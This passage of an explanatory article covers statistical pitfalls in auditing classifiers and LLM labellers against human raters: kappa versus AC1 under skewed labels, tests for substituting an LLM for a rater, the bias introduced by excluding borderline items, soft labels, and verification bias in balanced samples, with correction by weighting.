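In the same paper, GPT-5 scored the pictures, job application messages and humorous acronyms that participants made with the chatbot, and three people scored a sample of each. On the pictures, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average human score, while the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.39 on average. An average is easier to match than one person's scores because averaging cancels some of the raters' individual quirks. If all raters are equally reliable, a fourth person's scores should correlate at about 0.50 with the average of these three. By that standard,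 GPT-5 did slightly better than a person on pictures, but much worse on messages (0.17, against an expected 0.39) and acronyms (0.16, against 0.33). The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.30 for both people and GPT-5, but they look equal only because GPT-5 was compared with the average human score and the people with one another.

The result for LLMs was much stronger in Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a huge collection of web pages labelled by subject, type and difficulty. Six people labelled 1,150 documents in two groups of three. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and either of two LLMs. Each of the six agreed more with the LLMs than with the other people. Kappa between the two LLMs was 0.81.

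We would expect this if the LLMs were more consistent than the people and made few mistakes of their own, like the perfect classifier in the invented collection. It is good evidence that the LLMs followed whatever the six people had in common, but weaker evidence that the labels were right, since people and LLMs can share a misreading, and two LLMs with similar training can share many. The scoring may also have helped the LLMs. Annotators could give a document two labels, and the paper's version of kappa counts two annotations as agreeing if they have any label in common. It adjusts for chance matches, but an annotator who often adds a sensible second label may still score higher.

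People agreed with one another at roughly 0.5 in both studies, but the models' agreement with people differed greatly between the two. Low human agreement alone therefore doesn't explain a classifier's low score.

### Why kappa collapses when one label dominates

Yang's experts also judged whether each response was in the same language as the question. Pairs of experts agreed 99.0% of the time on average, but their mean kappa was only 0.17.

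As with the low kappa for the dogs' eyes described earlier, the cause is that nearly every item had the same label. The experts answered yes 99.3% of the time. Two people who answered yes that often at random would agree on 98.6% of items, so real agreement could add only 1.4 percentage points. The published figures fit a sample in which the experts answered no just four times in 600 judgements, and kappa depends almost entirely on those four answers. Two experts answered no to the same response, and one expert answered no to each of two others.

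Yang and colleagues therefore prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.99 for the same labels. AC1 uses kappa's formula but defines chance agreement differently. If both raters say yes to a share *q* of items, chance agreement is *q*² + (1 − *q*)² under kappa and 2*q*(1 − *q*) under AC1. When one label dominates, the first approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. The reasoning behind AC1 is that people guess only on hard items and that lopsided labels suggest few items were hard.

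That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose two raters never read the posts and each label a random 5% of them as threats. They agree on 90.5% of posts, almost always because both label the post harmless. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is 0.90. A high AC1 on a rare category can therefore come from raters who cannot recognise it.

In Yang's sample, the experts' agreement on the rare answer is more informative. When one expert said that the languages differed, another agreed only a quarter of the time, but there were only four such answers, too few to judge the raters either way. Neither coefficient can make up for the lack of examples, so the auditor would need a sample with more responses in the wrong language.

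When one label dominates, a low kappa can still mean that the classifier is doing badly, as it did for sadness in a study by Doan and colleagues. They report 90% agreement between GPT-4o mini and one of the authors, an F1 of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.26. They attribute the low kappa to the prevalence of sadness and put more trust in the other two figures. But the model marked 98 of the 100 posts as sad and recognised only two of the 12 in which that author saw no sadness. Calling every post sad would have given an F1 of 0.94.

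Kappa can be lower where raw agreement is higher. *Essential-Web v1.0* compares a large LLM and a much smaller one with the same reference LLMs. On the educational level of documents, the smaller model had higher raw agreement (98% against 96%) but lower kappa (0.79 against 0.88), because chance agreement was 91% for the smaller model and 72% for the larger. If an audit reports the full table of counts, readers can see whether a low kappa reflects frequent disagreement or high chance agreement.

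### Can a model stand in for a rater?

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) turn the comparison with people into a formal test. They first calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people who labelled the same collection. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. They then replace each person in turn with an LLM and recalculate alpha. The LLM passes if the average change in alpha, in either direction, is demonstrably smaller than a set margin. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

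GPT-4o mini passed the equivalence test on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. It failed on the truthfulness of political statements about Covid-19, although alpha only changed from 0.098 to 0.100. The estimates varied too much to establish equivalence, so the failure doesn't prove that the model labels differently from people.

The test has more serious problems. On the political statements, random labels came closer to passing than the LLM's labels did (p = 0.092, compared with 0.155). One bad rater in a group of 43 hardly affects alpha, especially when the human raters barely agree with each other. The calculation also treats each random resample of the data as a new observation, so drawing more resamples can lower the p-value without any new labels. And because it is an equivalence test, a model that raises agreement by more than the margin fails.

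*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) instead tests whether the model is at least nearly as good as a person. The test leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the LLM agrees with the remaining raters as well as the omitted rater did, allowing for a fixed margin. Across ten datasets, the six LLMs passed in some cases but not others.

Both tests need the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws a few human labels for each (three, for example), replaces one with the LLM's label and compares alpha before and after. By default, it allows the LLM to increase disagreement by up to 10%. The paper applies the test to 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations,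 or 35%. With the best of several prompting methods for each model, they passed in 47%, though some of that gain may come from picking the luckiest attempt. The test often needed only about 100 items.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. Simple arithmetic supports this advice: with a panel of three, random labels would pass if alpha was below about 0.13. Replacing one person with random labels cuts alpha to about a third, since only one of the three pairs still consists of two people. An alpha of 0.6 would therefore fall by 0.4, far more than the permitted 0.04, but an alpha of 0.1 would fall by only 0.07, which is within the permitted 0.09.

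A pass means that the LLM can replace one typical rater in a panel, for the same category and similar items. That can be a low standard. In the invented collection, three raters who each mislabel 5% of posts have an alpha of 0.45. Replacing one of them with the classifier lowers alpha to 0.43, well within the permitted loss of about 0.055, so the classifier would pass with enough items. But it flags 9,250 posts in a collection with 5,000 threats, and more than half of those flags are false alarms. One of these raters working alone would flag even more posts, 9,500.

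A pass also doesn't justify replacing the whole panel with the model. If three people make independent mistakes, their majority label is wrong on 0.7% of posts, whereas three copies of the classifier would mostly repeat the same mistakes. Because the test averages across raters, a model can also pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of them. Omar and colleagues warn of this and suggest testing each group separately if its view matters. A model that has passed still shouldn't supply the reference labels for an audit of itself or a closely related model, because the audit would miss too many shared mistakes.

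## What happens when borderline items are left out?

Suppose raters label a sample of 200 items and find 160 clear and 40 borderline. The classifier agrees with the raters on 152 of the clear items (95%) and 24 of the borderline ones (60%). Leaving out the borderline items raises the reported agreement from 88% to 95%.

In general, leaving out borderline items raises measured agreement by

share of borderline items × (agreement on clear items − agreement on borderline items),

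which here is 0.2 × 35, or 7 percentage points. Exclusion does little harm if borderline items are few, or if the classifier handles them about as well as the rest. A reader who sees only the 95% can't check either condition.

If nobody labelled the 40 borderline items, the classifier might have been right about none of them or all of them, so agreement on the whole sample could be anywhere from 76% (152 of 200) to 96% (192 of 200). The width of this range always equals the share of items left out. The security-document study mentioned at the start excluded only five of its 200 documents, so they could change its accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

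### Borderline according to whom?

An item may count as borderline because a rater says it is, because raters disagree about it, because the classifier gives it a middling score, or because the rater and the classifier disagree. These criteria select different items, and leaving those items out distorts the result in different ways.

Asking raters to mark unclear items is the simplest method, and it works even with a single rater. But some people admit doubt more readily than others, so the share of borderline items depends on who does the rating. Blinding matters here too, because a rater who can see the classifier's label may mark a post as unclear when they would otherwise have called the classifier wrong. In the example, raters and classifier disagree on eight clear items. If the raters had marked four of those as borderline, agreement on clear items would rise from 95% to 97.4%.

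Excluding items on which raters disagree is harder to bias in the classifier's favour, provided that the raters work blind. However, the number of exclusions grows with the number of raters. If each rater mislabels a random 5% of clear posts, two raters will split on 9.5% of them and five raters on 23%. On a contentious subject, excluding every item with any disagreement could remove most of the sample. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of comments, including disagreements over whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.

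Auditors can also combine raters' doubts with their disagreements. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, did this for street images used to train pedestrian detectors. The question was whether an object in the image was a human being, and the possible answers were yes, no and "can't tell". Their ambiguity score is

1 − (share of definite answers) × |2 × (share of yes among definite answers) − 1|.

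Five yeses give a score of 0, and five "can't tell" answers give 1. Four yeses and a no give 0.4, while four yeses and a "can't tell" give 0.2, so one "can't tell" adds half as much to the score as one no. A three-to-two split between yes and no gives 0.8. The auditor has to choose a cut-off, and Schwirten and colleagues tried 0.5 and 0.65.

Unlike the other criteria, a middling classifier score lets an auditor pick out borderline items across the whole collection without human labels. If a platform sends every post that scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a moderator, it makes sense to measure the classifier's accuracy only on the other posts. But a middling score is a poor guide to which posts people find unclear.

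In *Agreeing to Disagree*, which predates LLM classifiers, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) compared disagreement among classifiers with disagreement among people. They trained five slightly different classifiers, all based on the early language model BERT, to detect offensive tweets. They had five people label each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. The classifiers split three to two on 3,371 of these tweets. According to the published counts, people split three to two on 34% of those 3,371 tweets and were unanimous on 35%. People also split three to two on a third of the tweets that all five classifiers called offensive.

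Excluding middling scores also leaves the classifier's confident mistakes in the sample, so it removes few errors if the classifier is badly overconfident, as Jev was on the empathy task.

Excluding every item on which the rater and the classifier disagree removes all the errors, so agreement on the remaining items is 100%, even for a classifier that labels at random. Few auditors would do this openly, but they can easily do a milder version without meaning to. Suppose an auditor rereads the 24 disagreements in the example, decides that 16 are debatable and drops those. Reported agreement is now 95.7% (176 of 184), slightly higher than if the auditor had dropped all 40 borderline items. The other 24 borderline items are just as debatable, but they stay in the sample and count as agreements because the classifier happened to match the raters on them.

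### Why classifiers score worse where people disagree

Leonardelli and colleagues also tested a classifier separately on tweets with different levels of human agreement, after balancing the data so that offensive tweets were equally common at each level. They then collected the systems from OffensEval 2020, a contest for offensive-language classifiers, and had five people relabel 1,173 of the contest's test tweets. The table shows their own classifier's F1 and the average F1 of 81 contest entries.

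| How the five raters voted | Leonardelli and colleagues' classifier | OffensEval entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.574 | 0.656 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on balanced data, so their classifier did only slightly better than chance on the most disputed tweets. Most contest entries had official scores above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues attribute these high scores partly to the test set, because raters agreed unanimously on 76% of the relabelled tweets and split three to two on fewer than 10%.

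Binder, Vogt and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Classifying Kano Model Factors in App Reviews*, found a similar pattern in a less contentious task. They sorted reviews by whether, for example, users took a feature for granted or were delighted by it. Misclassifications were correlated with disagreement between the two people who had labelled the reviews.

All of these classifiers predate current LLMs, which are better at recognising irony and implied meaning and so should do better on some disputed items. But part of the drop comes from the reference labels, and a better model can't remove that part. If 60% of people would call a tweet offensive, a panel of five would reach the opposite verdict about 32% of the time. Even a classifier that always gave the majority view of the whole population would match the panel's verdict on only 68% of such tweets, so 60% agreement on borderline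 items is weak but not terrible.

The labels of disputed items still have value. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier only on tweets with three-to-two votes, and its F1 was 0.639. When they replaced those labels with random ones, F1 fell to 0.505, so the narrow majorities evidently contained information about what people find offensive. When the researchers read the disputed tweets, they found many that lacked context, such as replies to a post the raters couldn't see. They also found rhetorical questions and anger without a clear target, but little sign of careless rating.

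### What disappears with the borderline items

Borderline items can be a small part of a collection and still account for most of the classifier's misses. Suppose that 6,000 of the 100,000 posts in the invented collection are borderline: 1,000 of the 5,000 threats and 5,000 of the 95,000 harmless posts. Someone with the full context could tell which are threats. The classifier labels 60% of each group correctly, so it catches 600 of the borderline threats, misses 400, and falsely flags 2,000 of the borderline harmless posts.

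| Measure | All posts | Clear posts only | Possible range if nobody labels the borderline posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 97.5% | 52.7–98.5% |
| Specificity | 95% | 96.9% | 94.2–97.1% |
| Precision | 48.6% | 58.6% | 42.2–70.3% |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 97.0% | 91.2–97.2% |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.47–0.82 |

Leaving out the borderline posts, which are 6% of the total, removes 400 of the 500 missed threats from the audit. The classifier then appears to miss one threat in 40, when it actually misses one in ten.

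As the last column shows, the clear posts alone narrow accuracy to a range of 6 points, equal to the share of posts left out, but recall could be anywhere from 53% to 98%. The classifier leaves 3,400 borderline posts unflagged, almost as many as the 4,000 clear threats, so recall depends heavily on how many of them are threats. When a category is rare, readers can therefore learn very little about recall from an auditor's statement that "only 6%" of items were ambiguous. The number of threats in the collection is just as uncertain.

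The assumption that threats are borderline more often than harmless posts are is realistic. Leonardelli and colleagues had deliberately oversampled tweets their classifiers disagreed on, so they estimated how raters would vote across the 400,000 tweets they had started with. They estimated that only 12% of all tweets would split raters three to two. Their estimates imply that this group contains 39% of the offensive tweets and 9% of the others. An auditor who kept only unanimous items would lose about 70% of the offensive tweets and 26% of the inoffensive ones.

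Medical researchers have known about the same problem since the 1970s. A blood test for cancer can look excellent when tested on patients with advanced tumours and on healthy volunteers, but may do much worse among the people who need it, who have early disease or another illness with similar symptoms. This is called spectrum bias, because the first group represents only the two ends of the spectrum. An audit of obvious threats and obviously harmless posts has the same weakness. Under STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should also explain how they handled indeterminate results.

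The excluded items may also have something in common besides being hard. When Schwirten and colleagues removed ambiguous images from their test set, every measure of the pedestrian detector's performance improved. The removed images disproportionately showed people partly hidden behind other objects. A detector needs to find people like this, such as someone stepping out from behind a parked car, so an average that omits them is hard to interpret. Someone auditing a threat classifier should likewise check whether the excluded posts are mostly in one dialect, on one topic or aimed at one group.

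Excluding borderline items can also remove the judgments of a minority of raters. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that disagreement about hate speech may reflect differences of opinion between groups, and that the group a statement targets may be a small fraction of the raters. Suppose that 10% of raters belong to a certain community, and that everyone in it recognises a post as a threat while nobody outside does. About 59% of random five-person panels will include nobody from the community and will unanimously label the post harmless. Nearly all other panels will split. If the auditor drops every post that splits a panel, nearly all the posts of this kind that remain will be labelled harmless, and the audit will count the classifier as correct when it misses the threat.

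### When it makes sense to leave them out

Some items have no correct label. If a post says only "you'll see", and no other context is available, a disagreement between the rater and the classifier isn't evidence that either is wrong. Counting these disagreements as errors can make a good classifier look bad.

Dropping disputed items is also an effective way to remove careless mistakes. In the previous section, three raters each mislabelled a random 5% of posts, and their majority vote gave the classifier a measured recall of 79.6% when its true recall was 90%. Suppose instead that two of these raters label every post and the auditor drops the posts on which they differ. The remaining posts labelled as threats will be 4,512 real threats and 238 harmless posts that both raters mislabelled. Measured recall is then 85.8%, which is closer to the truth than the majority vote's result and requires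 two labels per post instead of three.

This works only because the raters' mistakes in that example are random, and so are as common on easy posts as on hard ones. An auditor can check whether real disagreements come from random mistakes by showing raters the same items again after a while. Raters who slipped will often change their answer, while those with a settled opinion will repeat it. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used a collection of online comments that included about 100,000 such repeated ratings. When 55% to 60% of raters called a comment toxic, people who rated it twice contradicted themselves 29% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had been guessing. So most of the disagreement was between people with settled opinions.

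Auditors also have good reason to exclude borderline items when they only want to test clear cases. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HATECHECK*, wrote 3,901 short test sentences to find specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. Five trained annotators checked each sentence. In 22 cases, fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, and the researchers removed those sentences. They had generated most sentences from templates by inserting the names of different groups, so they also removed all the other sentences from the same templates to keep coverage equal across groups. In total, they removed 173 sentences, or 4.4%. They had already decided not to test humour, because the campaigners they interviewed and the earlier research didn't agree on when a joke is hateful.

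These exclusions did not depend on any classifier's answers, and the researchers published the annotations of the removed sentences. The clear cases that remained were still hard enough to be informative. Three of the four classifiers tested were right about fewer than 13% of the sentences that deny something hateful, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die. Because these sentences were clear cases, the failures can't be explained as differences of opinion. But the test measures how classifiers handle particular kinds of clear sentence, so its scores are not estimates of accuracy on real posts.

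Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used a more elaborate rule. They wanted clear examples of texts that imply ambition or envy, which they would use to train detectors for those concepts inside LLMs. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and four people checked its work on a sample. Each person gave every text a label and could also mark it as borderline. The researchers kept a text only if

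- all four gave the same label and no more than one of them marked it as borderline;
- three of the four gave the same label and nobody marked it as borderline; or
- three of the four gave the same label and only the dissenter marked it as borderline.

A text is kept only if the majority would hold even if the unsure person changed their mind. If four people agree and one of them is unsure, the worst outcome is three to one, so the text stays. If three of the four agree and one of those three is unsure, the vote could become a tie, so the text is dropped. This is better than dropping every doubtful item, because it keeps texts where one person's doubt couldn't change the majority.

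The exclusions still leave GPT-4o's accuracy on the full samples uncertain. They reduced the ambition sample from 397 texts to 360 and the envy sample from 500 to 471. GPT-4o's accuracy on the remaining texts was 98% for ambition and 93% for envy. Depending on how it did on the excluded texts, its accuracy on the full samples could be anywhere from 89% to 98% for ambition and from 88% to 93% for envy. The researchers had aimed for more than 90% accuracy on the hand-labelled examples, which GPT-4o may or may not have reached on the full samples.

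An audit that leaves out borderline items supports claims only about how the classifier handles clear ones. Its result can't be applied to the whole collection, where the classifier will label borderline posts too. Gordon and colleagues object to exclusion because disputed items still exist after deployment, and removing them hides beliefs that the classifier's users still hold.

### Scoring the borderline items

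The easiest alternative to excluding borderline items is to have raters label every item and mark the borderline ones, so that the auditor can report results for each group separately. In the 200-item example, the auditor would report 95% for clear items, 60% for borderline items and 88% overall. If some items are impossible to label, the auditor can report the best and worst cases, as in the table above.

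Another option is to replace the single reference label with the share of raters who chose each label, often called a soft label. If three of five raters call a post a threat, the classifier scores 0.6 points for flagging it and 0.4 for leaving it unflagged. Suppose five raters labelled each of the 200 items, agreed unanimously on the clear ones and split three to two on every borderline one. The classifier scores 152 points on the clear items. On the borderline ones it matches the majority 24 times and the minority 16 times, which adds 20.8 points and brings the total to 172.8 out of 200, or 86.4%. A classifier that matched the majority every time would score 92%, so only 5.6 percentage points of the shortfall are due to the classifier's choices. The other 8 are due to disagreement among raters, and no yes-or-no classifier could recover them.

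Gordon and colleagues developed a more careful version of this method. Some of the disagreement in the raw votes comes from people who slipped and would usually have given the other label. They therefore estimate the chance *p* that a person's answer differs from their usual one. If people contradict themselves on a share *r* of repeated items, then

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

For the comments described above, *r* is 0.291 and *p* is about 0.18. The paper then applies the previous section's correction for random mistakes to the votes on each comment, using *p* as the error rate, which turns a 60–40 vote into roughly 65–35. The classifier's score then depends on how many people's usual opinions it matches.

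On the toxicity data, a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label would have a precision of 77% by this method. Its recall would be 49%, because about half of all individual judgements that a comment is toxic are about comments that most raters consider acceptable. A real classifier's recall fell from 83% when measured against majority labels to 50% when measured by this method. The method made little difference on a task in which people identified the meaning of an ambiguous word, where the hypothetical classifier still scored 99.7%. It is therefore most useful for categories that people disagree about.

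It also has a weakness that Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that each person has one preferred answer, but a rater might be equally happy with either, and their vote wouldn't show that. If five people vote yes and five vote no, the post may be controversial, with half of them certain that it's a threat and half certain that it isn't. Or it may be unclear, and all ten think that it could be read either way but picked an answer because the form required one.

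*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that forced yes-or-no answers alone can't distinguish these two situations. The paper traces such items to two sources. An item is ambiguous if it lacks context, like a reply shown without the original post. It is vague if the category's definition is incomplete, as when the codebook doesn't say whether wishing someone dead counts as a threat. An auditor can reduce ambiguity by showing raters the whole conversation, as long as the classifier sees it too, and can reduce vagueness by improving the codebook.

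For the items that remain, they recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Alternatively, raters could select every label they find acceptable. If an auditor already has a large set of yes-or-no labels, asking both kinds of question about a small subset can recover much of the missing information. In their experiments, 100 ratings of each kind were almost as useful as full information.

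Allowing more than one acceptable label can change which model ranks first. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight LLMs on 11 rating tasks. When they scored the models on the toxicity of comments using forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small came seventh. When they allowed for comments with two acceptable labels, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched the human ones 30% less well. This happens because models and people differ in which label they pick when more than one seems acceptable. When three of the models were forced to judge whether a summary was fluent and answered "no", the chance that they would also have accepted "yes" ranged from 10% to 53%. Nobody had asked the human raters which labels they would accept, so the researchers simulated those answers under a range of assumptions. The experiment, which used older models, shows that rankings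 can change this much, but not how often they do in practice.

A "maybe" label also lets the people who will use the classifier decide how to treat doubtful items. Suppose that raters answer "maybe" for all 6,000 borderline posts in the invented collection. A team that refers possible threats to the police for a closer look would want to see the doubtful posts, so it should count "maybe" as yes. There are then 10,000 posts to find, and the classifier has a recall of 65% and a precision of 70.3%. A platform that deletes threats automatically might want to leave doubtful posts alone and count "maybe" as no. The same classifier then has a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 42.2%.

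## What does a balanced sample show, and what does it hide?

An auditor would have to label about 2,000 random posts from the invented collection to find 100 threats, so many auditors balance their samples.

One way to balance a sample is by the human label. Raters label a large random sample, and the auditor keeps all the threats and an equal number of harmless posts. The other way is to balance by the classifier's label, drawing 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts before anyone rates them. This takes far fewer labels to find the same number of threats. About 49 of the 100 flagged posts will be threats, while a random sample of 200 posts would contain only about ten. Some auditors do both. They draw equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, have them rated, and then discard posts from whichever human-label category is larger until the two are equal.

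The table shows the result each sample would give if the raters made no mistakes and every group of posts in the sample were perfectly typical.

| Measure | Whole collection | Balanced by human label | Balanced by classifier's label | Balanced by classifier's label, then by human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Precision | 48.6% | 94.7% | 48.6% | 74.4% |
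| Accuracy | 94.8% | 92.5% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

### Which figures survive

Balancing by the human label preserves recall and specificity. The classifier catches 90 of the 100 threats and wrongly flags five of the 100 harmless posts, the same rates as in the full collection. But the sample has one harmless post for every threat, while the collection has 19, so the sample leaves out most of the false alarms. Precision in the sample is 90 of 95, or 94.7%. In the full collection, more than half of the flags are wrong, but a moderator who relied on the sample's precision would expect only one in 19 to be wrong.

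Balancing the sample by the classifier's label preserves precision, because the 100 flagged posts are a random sample of all flagged posts, but it distorts recall and specificity. Unflagged posts make up 91% of the collection but only half of the sample, so the sample contains too few missed threats and too many false alarms. In the sample, the classifier appears to miss one threat in 90 and to flag a third of harmless posts. In the full collection, it misses one threat in ten and flags one harmless post in 20.

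Balancing a sample twice doesn't preserve precision, recall or specificity. The second step discards about two-thirds of the harmless posts at random, which cuts the false alarms from 51 to 17 and raises precision to 74.4%. It doesn't correct recall or specificity, because random discarding doesn't change the share of harmless posts that the classifier flagged.

The final kappa of 0.65 is close to the true 0.61 only by coincidence. If only 1% of posts were threats, the same classifier would have a kappa of 0.25 on the whole collection and 0.53 on the twice-balanced sample.

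### Verification bias

Medical statisticians use the term "verification bias" for the distortion of recall and specificity. It arises when a test's result influences who gets a definitive diagnosis. Doctors mostly do biopsies on patients whose scans look abnormal, so many cancers that the scans missed never enter the figures. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with 500 hypothetical patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan was abnormal in 50 of the 55 with cancer, a sensitivity of 91%, and normal in 35 of the 60 without cancer, a specificity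 of 58%.

The correction assumes that patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. About 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans would then have cancer, along with 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 57% and the corrected specificity is 91%, so sensitivity is lower than specificity, the reverse of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

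Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Precision is free of this bias only if an item's chance of selection depends only on the classifier's label. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the predictive value of a medical test, the equivalent of precision, can also be wrong if doctors consider other information about the patient when deciding whose result to verify. An auditor who picks the most widely shared flagged posts, or those with the highest scores, will get the wrong precision for flagged posts in general.

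Giving the two halves of a balanced sample to different raters causes another problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for patients with positive results than for those with negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Something similar could happen if experts studied the flagged posts while crowd workers skimmed the unflagged ones, because the crowd workers might overlook the same veiled threats that the classifier missed.

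### Repairing the sample with weights

An auditor who has balanced the sample by the classifier's label can correct the figures without labelling more posts. Each of the 100 flagged posts in the sample stands for 92.5 flagged posts in the collection (9,250 / 100), and each of the 100 unflagged posts stands for 907.5 (90,750 / 100). Multiplying each count by its sampling weight restores the original table.

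| Group | Average number in the sample | Weight | Number in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, threat | 48.649 | 92.5 | 4,500 |
| Flagged, harmless | 51.351 | 92.5 | 4,750 |
| Unflagged, threat | 0.551 | 907.5 | 500 |
| Unflagged, harmless | 99.449 | 907.5 | 90,250 |

Every measure calculated from the last column is correct. For a single test, the Begg and Greenes method is equivalent to this one. In the cancer example, each biopsied patient counts as 1.33 patients if the scan was abnormal and as 10 if it was normal.

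Real samples contain whole posts, though, and more than half of such samples would contain no missed threats. Suppose 49 of the 100 flagged posts are threats. The weighted recall is 100% if raters find no threats among the unflagged posts, 83% if they find one and 71% if they find two. No possible result is close to the true 90%. Weighting removes the bias, but rare misses are still hard to estimate from a small sample, as described earlier.

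Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical studies. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The corrected sensitivity was 100% because no missed case was found, but a single one would have reduced it to 70%.

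Weights also magnify the raters' mistakes. If raters mislabel 1% of harmless posts as threats, they will find about one false "missed threat" among 100 unflagged posts, and it will count as 907.5 misses. On average, this adds about 900 false misses to the 500 real ones. It therefore makes sense to spend extra effort on the unflagged half, for example by having several people label each post.

### Sampling by score

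If the classifier gives a score, the auditor can divide the collection into more than two groups and sample most heavily where mistakes are likely. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this after using Jev, the model that was overconfident on the empathy task described earlier, to search police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy. The researchers checked a large share of the reports with ambiguous scores and a random selection of those with high or low scores. They weighted each report by the inverse of its chance of selection. Raters saw only the text, in shuffled order and without Jev's probabilities.

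The estimates are valid even if the scores are poor. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the model's confidence is used only to divide the collection into groups. The estimates are valid because items are sampled randomly within each group and weighted correctly. Good scores make the estimates vary less. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated audits of 600 items each. With purely random samples, the estimates of recall had a spread of 0.034 around a true value of 0.95. With 60 items from each of ten score bands, the spread was 0.014. The spread for precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

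This method can make the estimate worse if the classifier is overconfident. Suppose that 5,000 of the unflagged posts in the invented collection have middling scores, and that the auditor checks 60 of them and 40 of the other 85,750. Each missed threat found among the middling posts adds 83 to the estimated total, while each one found among the others adds 2,144. The estimate is therefore steadier than with a plain sample of 100 if most of the missed threats have middling scores, but more erratic if the classifier is confidently wrong about many of them.

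### Why not discard the surplus?

Some auditors try to restore the collection's mix by discarding labelled items. In the invented collection, 9.25% of posts are flagged, so an auditor with 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts would keep all the unflagged posts and only about ten flagged ones to match that share. The estimate of precision then uses about ten posts instead of 100, which roughly triples its margin of error. Weighting gives the same answer on average and uses all 200 labels.

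In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) tested a similar choice on a standard collection of photographs. They used an image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, which appeared in one picture in 1,000. To estimate the classifier's precision if agamas appeared in one picture in 100, they could either keep every picture and adjust the result by formula, or discard about 90% of the pictures without agamas. They tried the second method with 30 different random selections. Although each selection still had 5,000 pictures, the results varied considerably because the discarded pictures contained most of the evidence about false alarms.

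Two of these researchers, Brabec and Machlica, had earlier given somewhat different advice in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018). They wanted test sets to resemble the real mix as closely as possible, ideally with no sampling, and offered adjustment as a fallback. The 2020 paper instead recommends collecting enough of each category to measure recall and the false-alarm rate well, and then adjusting. This is better advice for a human audit, where every label costs money and keeping the real mix would mean labelling thousands of harmless posts to find enough examples of a rare category.

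### An audit that balanced twice

For *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues wanted people to judge which values, such as equality or tradition, posts on X express. They first used GPT-4o to filter out posts that most people wouldn't understand, which left 89,383 of 142,652. To check the filter, they drew 100 posts it had kept and 100 it had removed. Three of the authors labelled these posts using a codebook, and by majority vote they judged 121 comprehensible and 79 not.

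The researchers then discarded 42 of the posts that humans had rated comprehensible, leaving 158 posts split equally between comprehensible and incomprehensible. They also repeated the calculation with only the posts on which all three raters agreed. Of these, 85 were comprehensible and 48 incomprehensible, so they cut the comprehensible posts to 48.

| Published figure | Majority label, 158 posts | Unanimous label, 96 posts |
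|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The second set of figures is higher, but it leaves out the disputed posts and uses fewer than half of the 200 labels. Epstein and colleagues don't say whether the raters could see the filter's verdicts.

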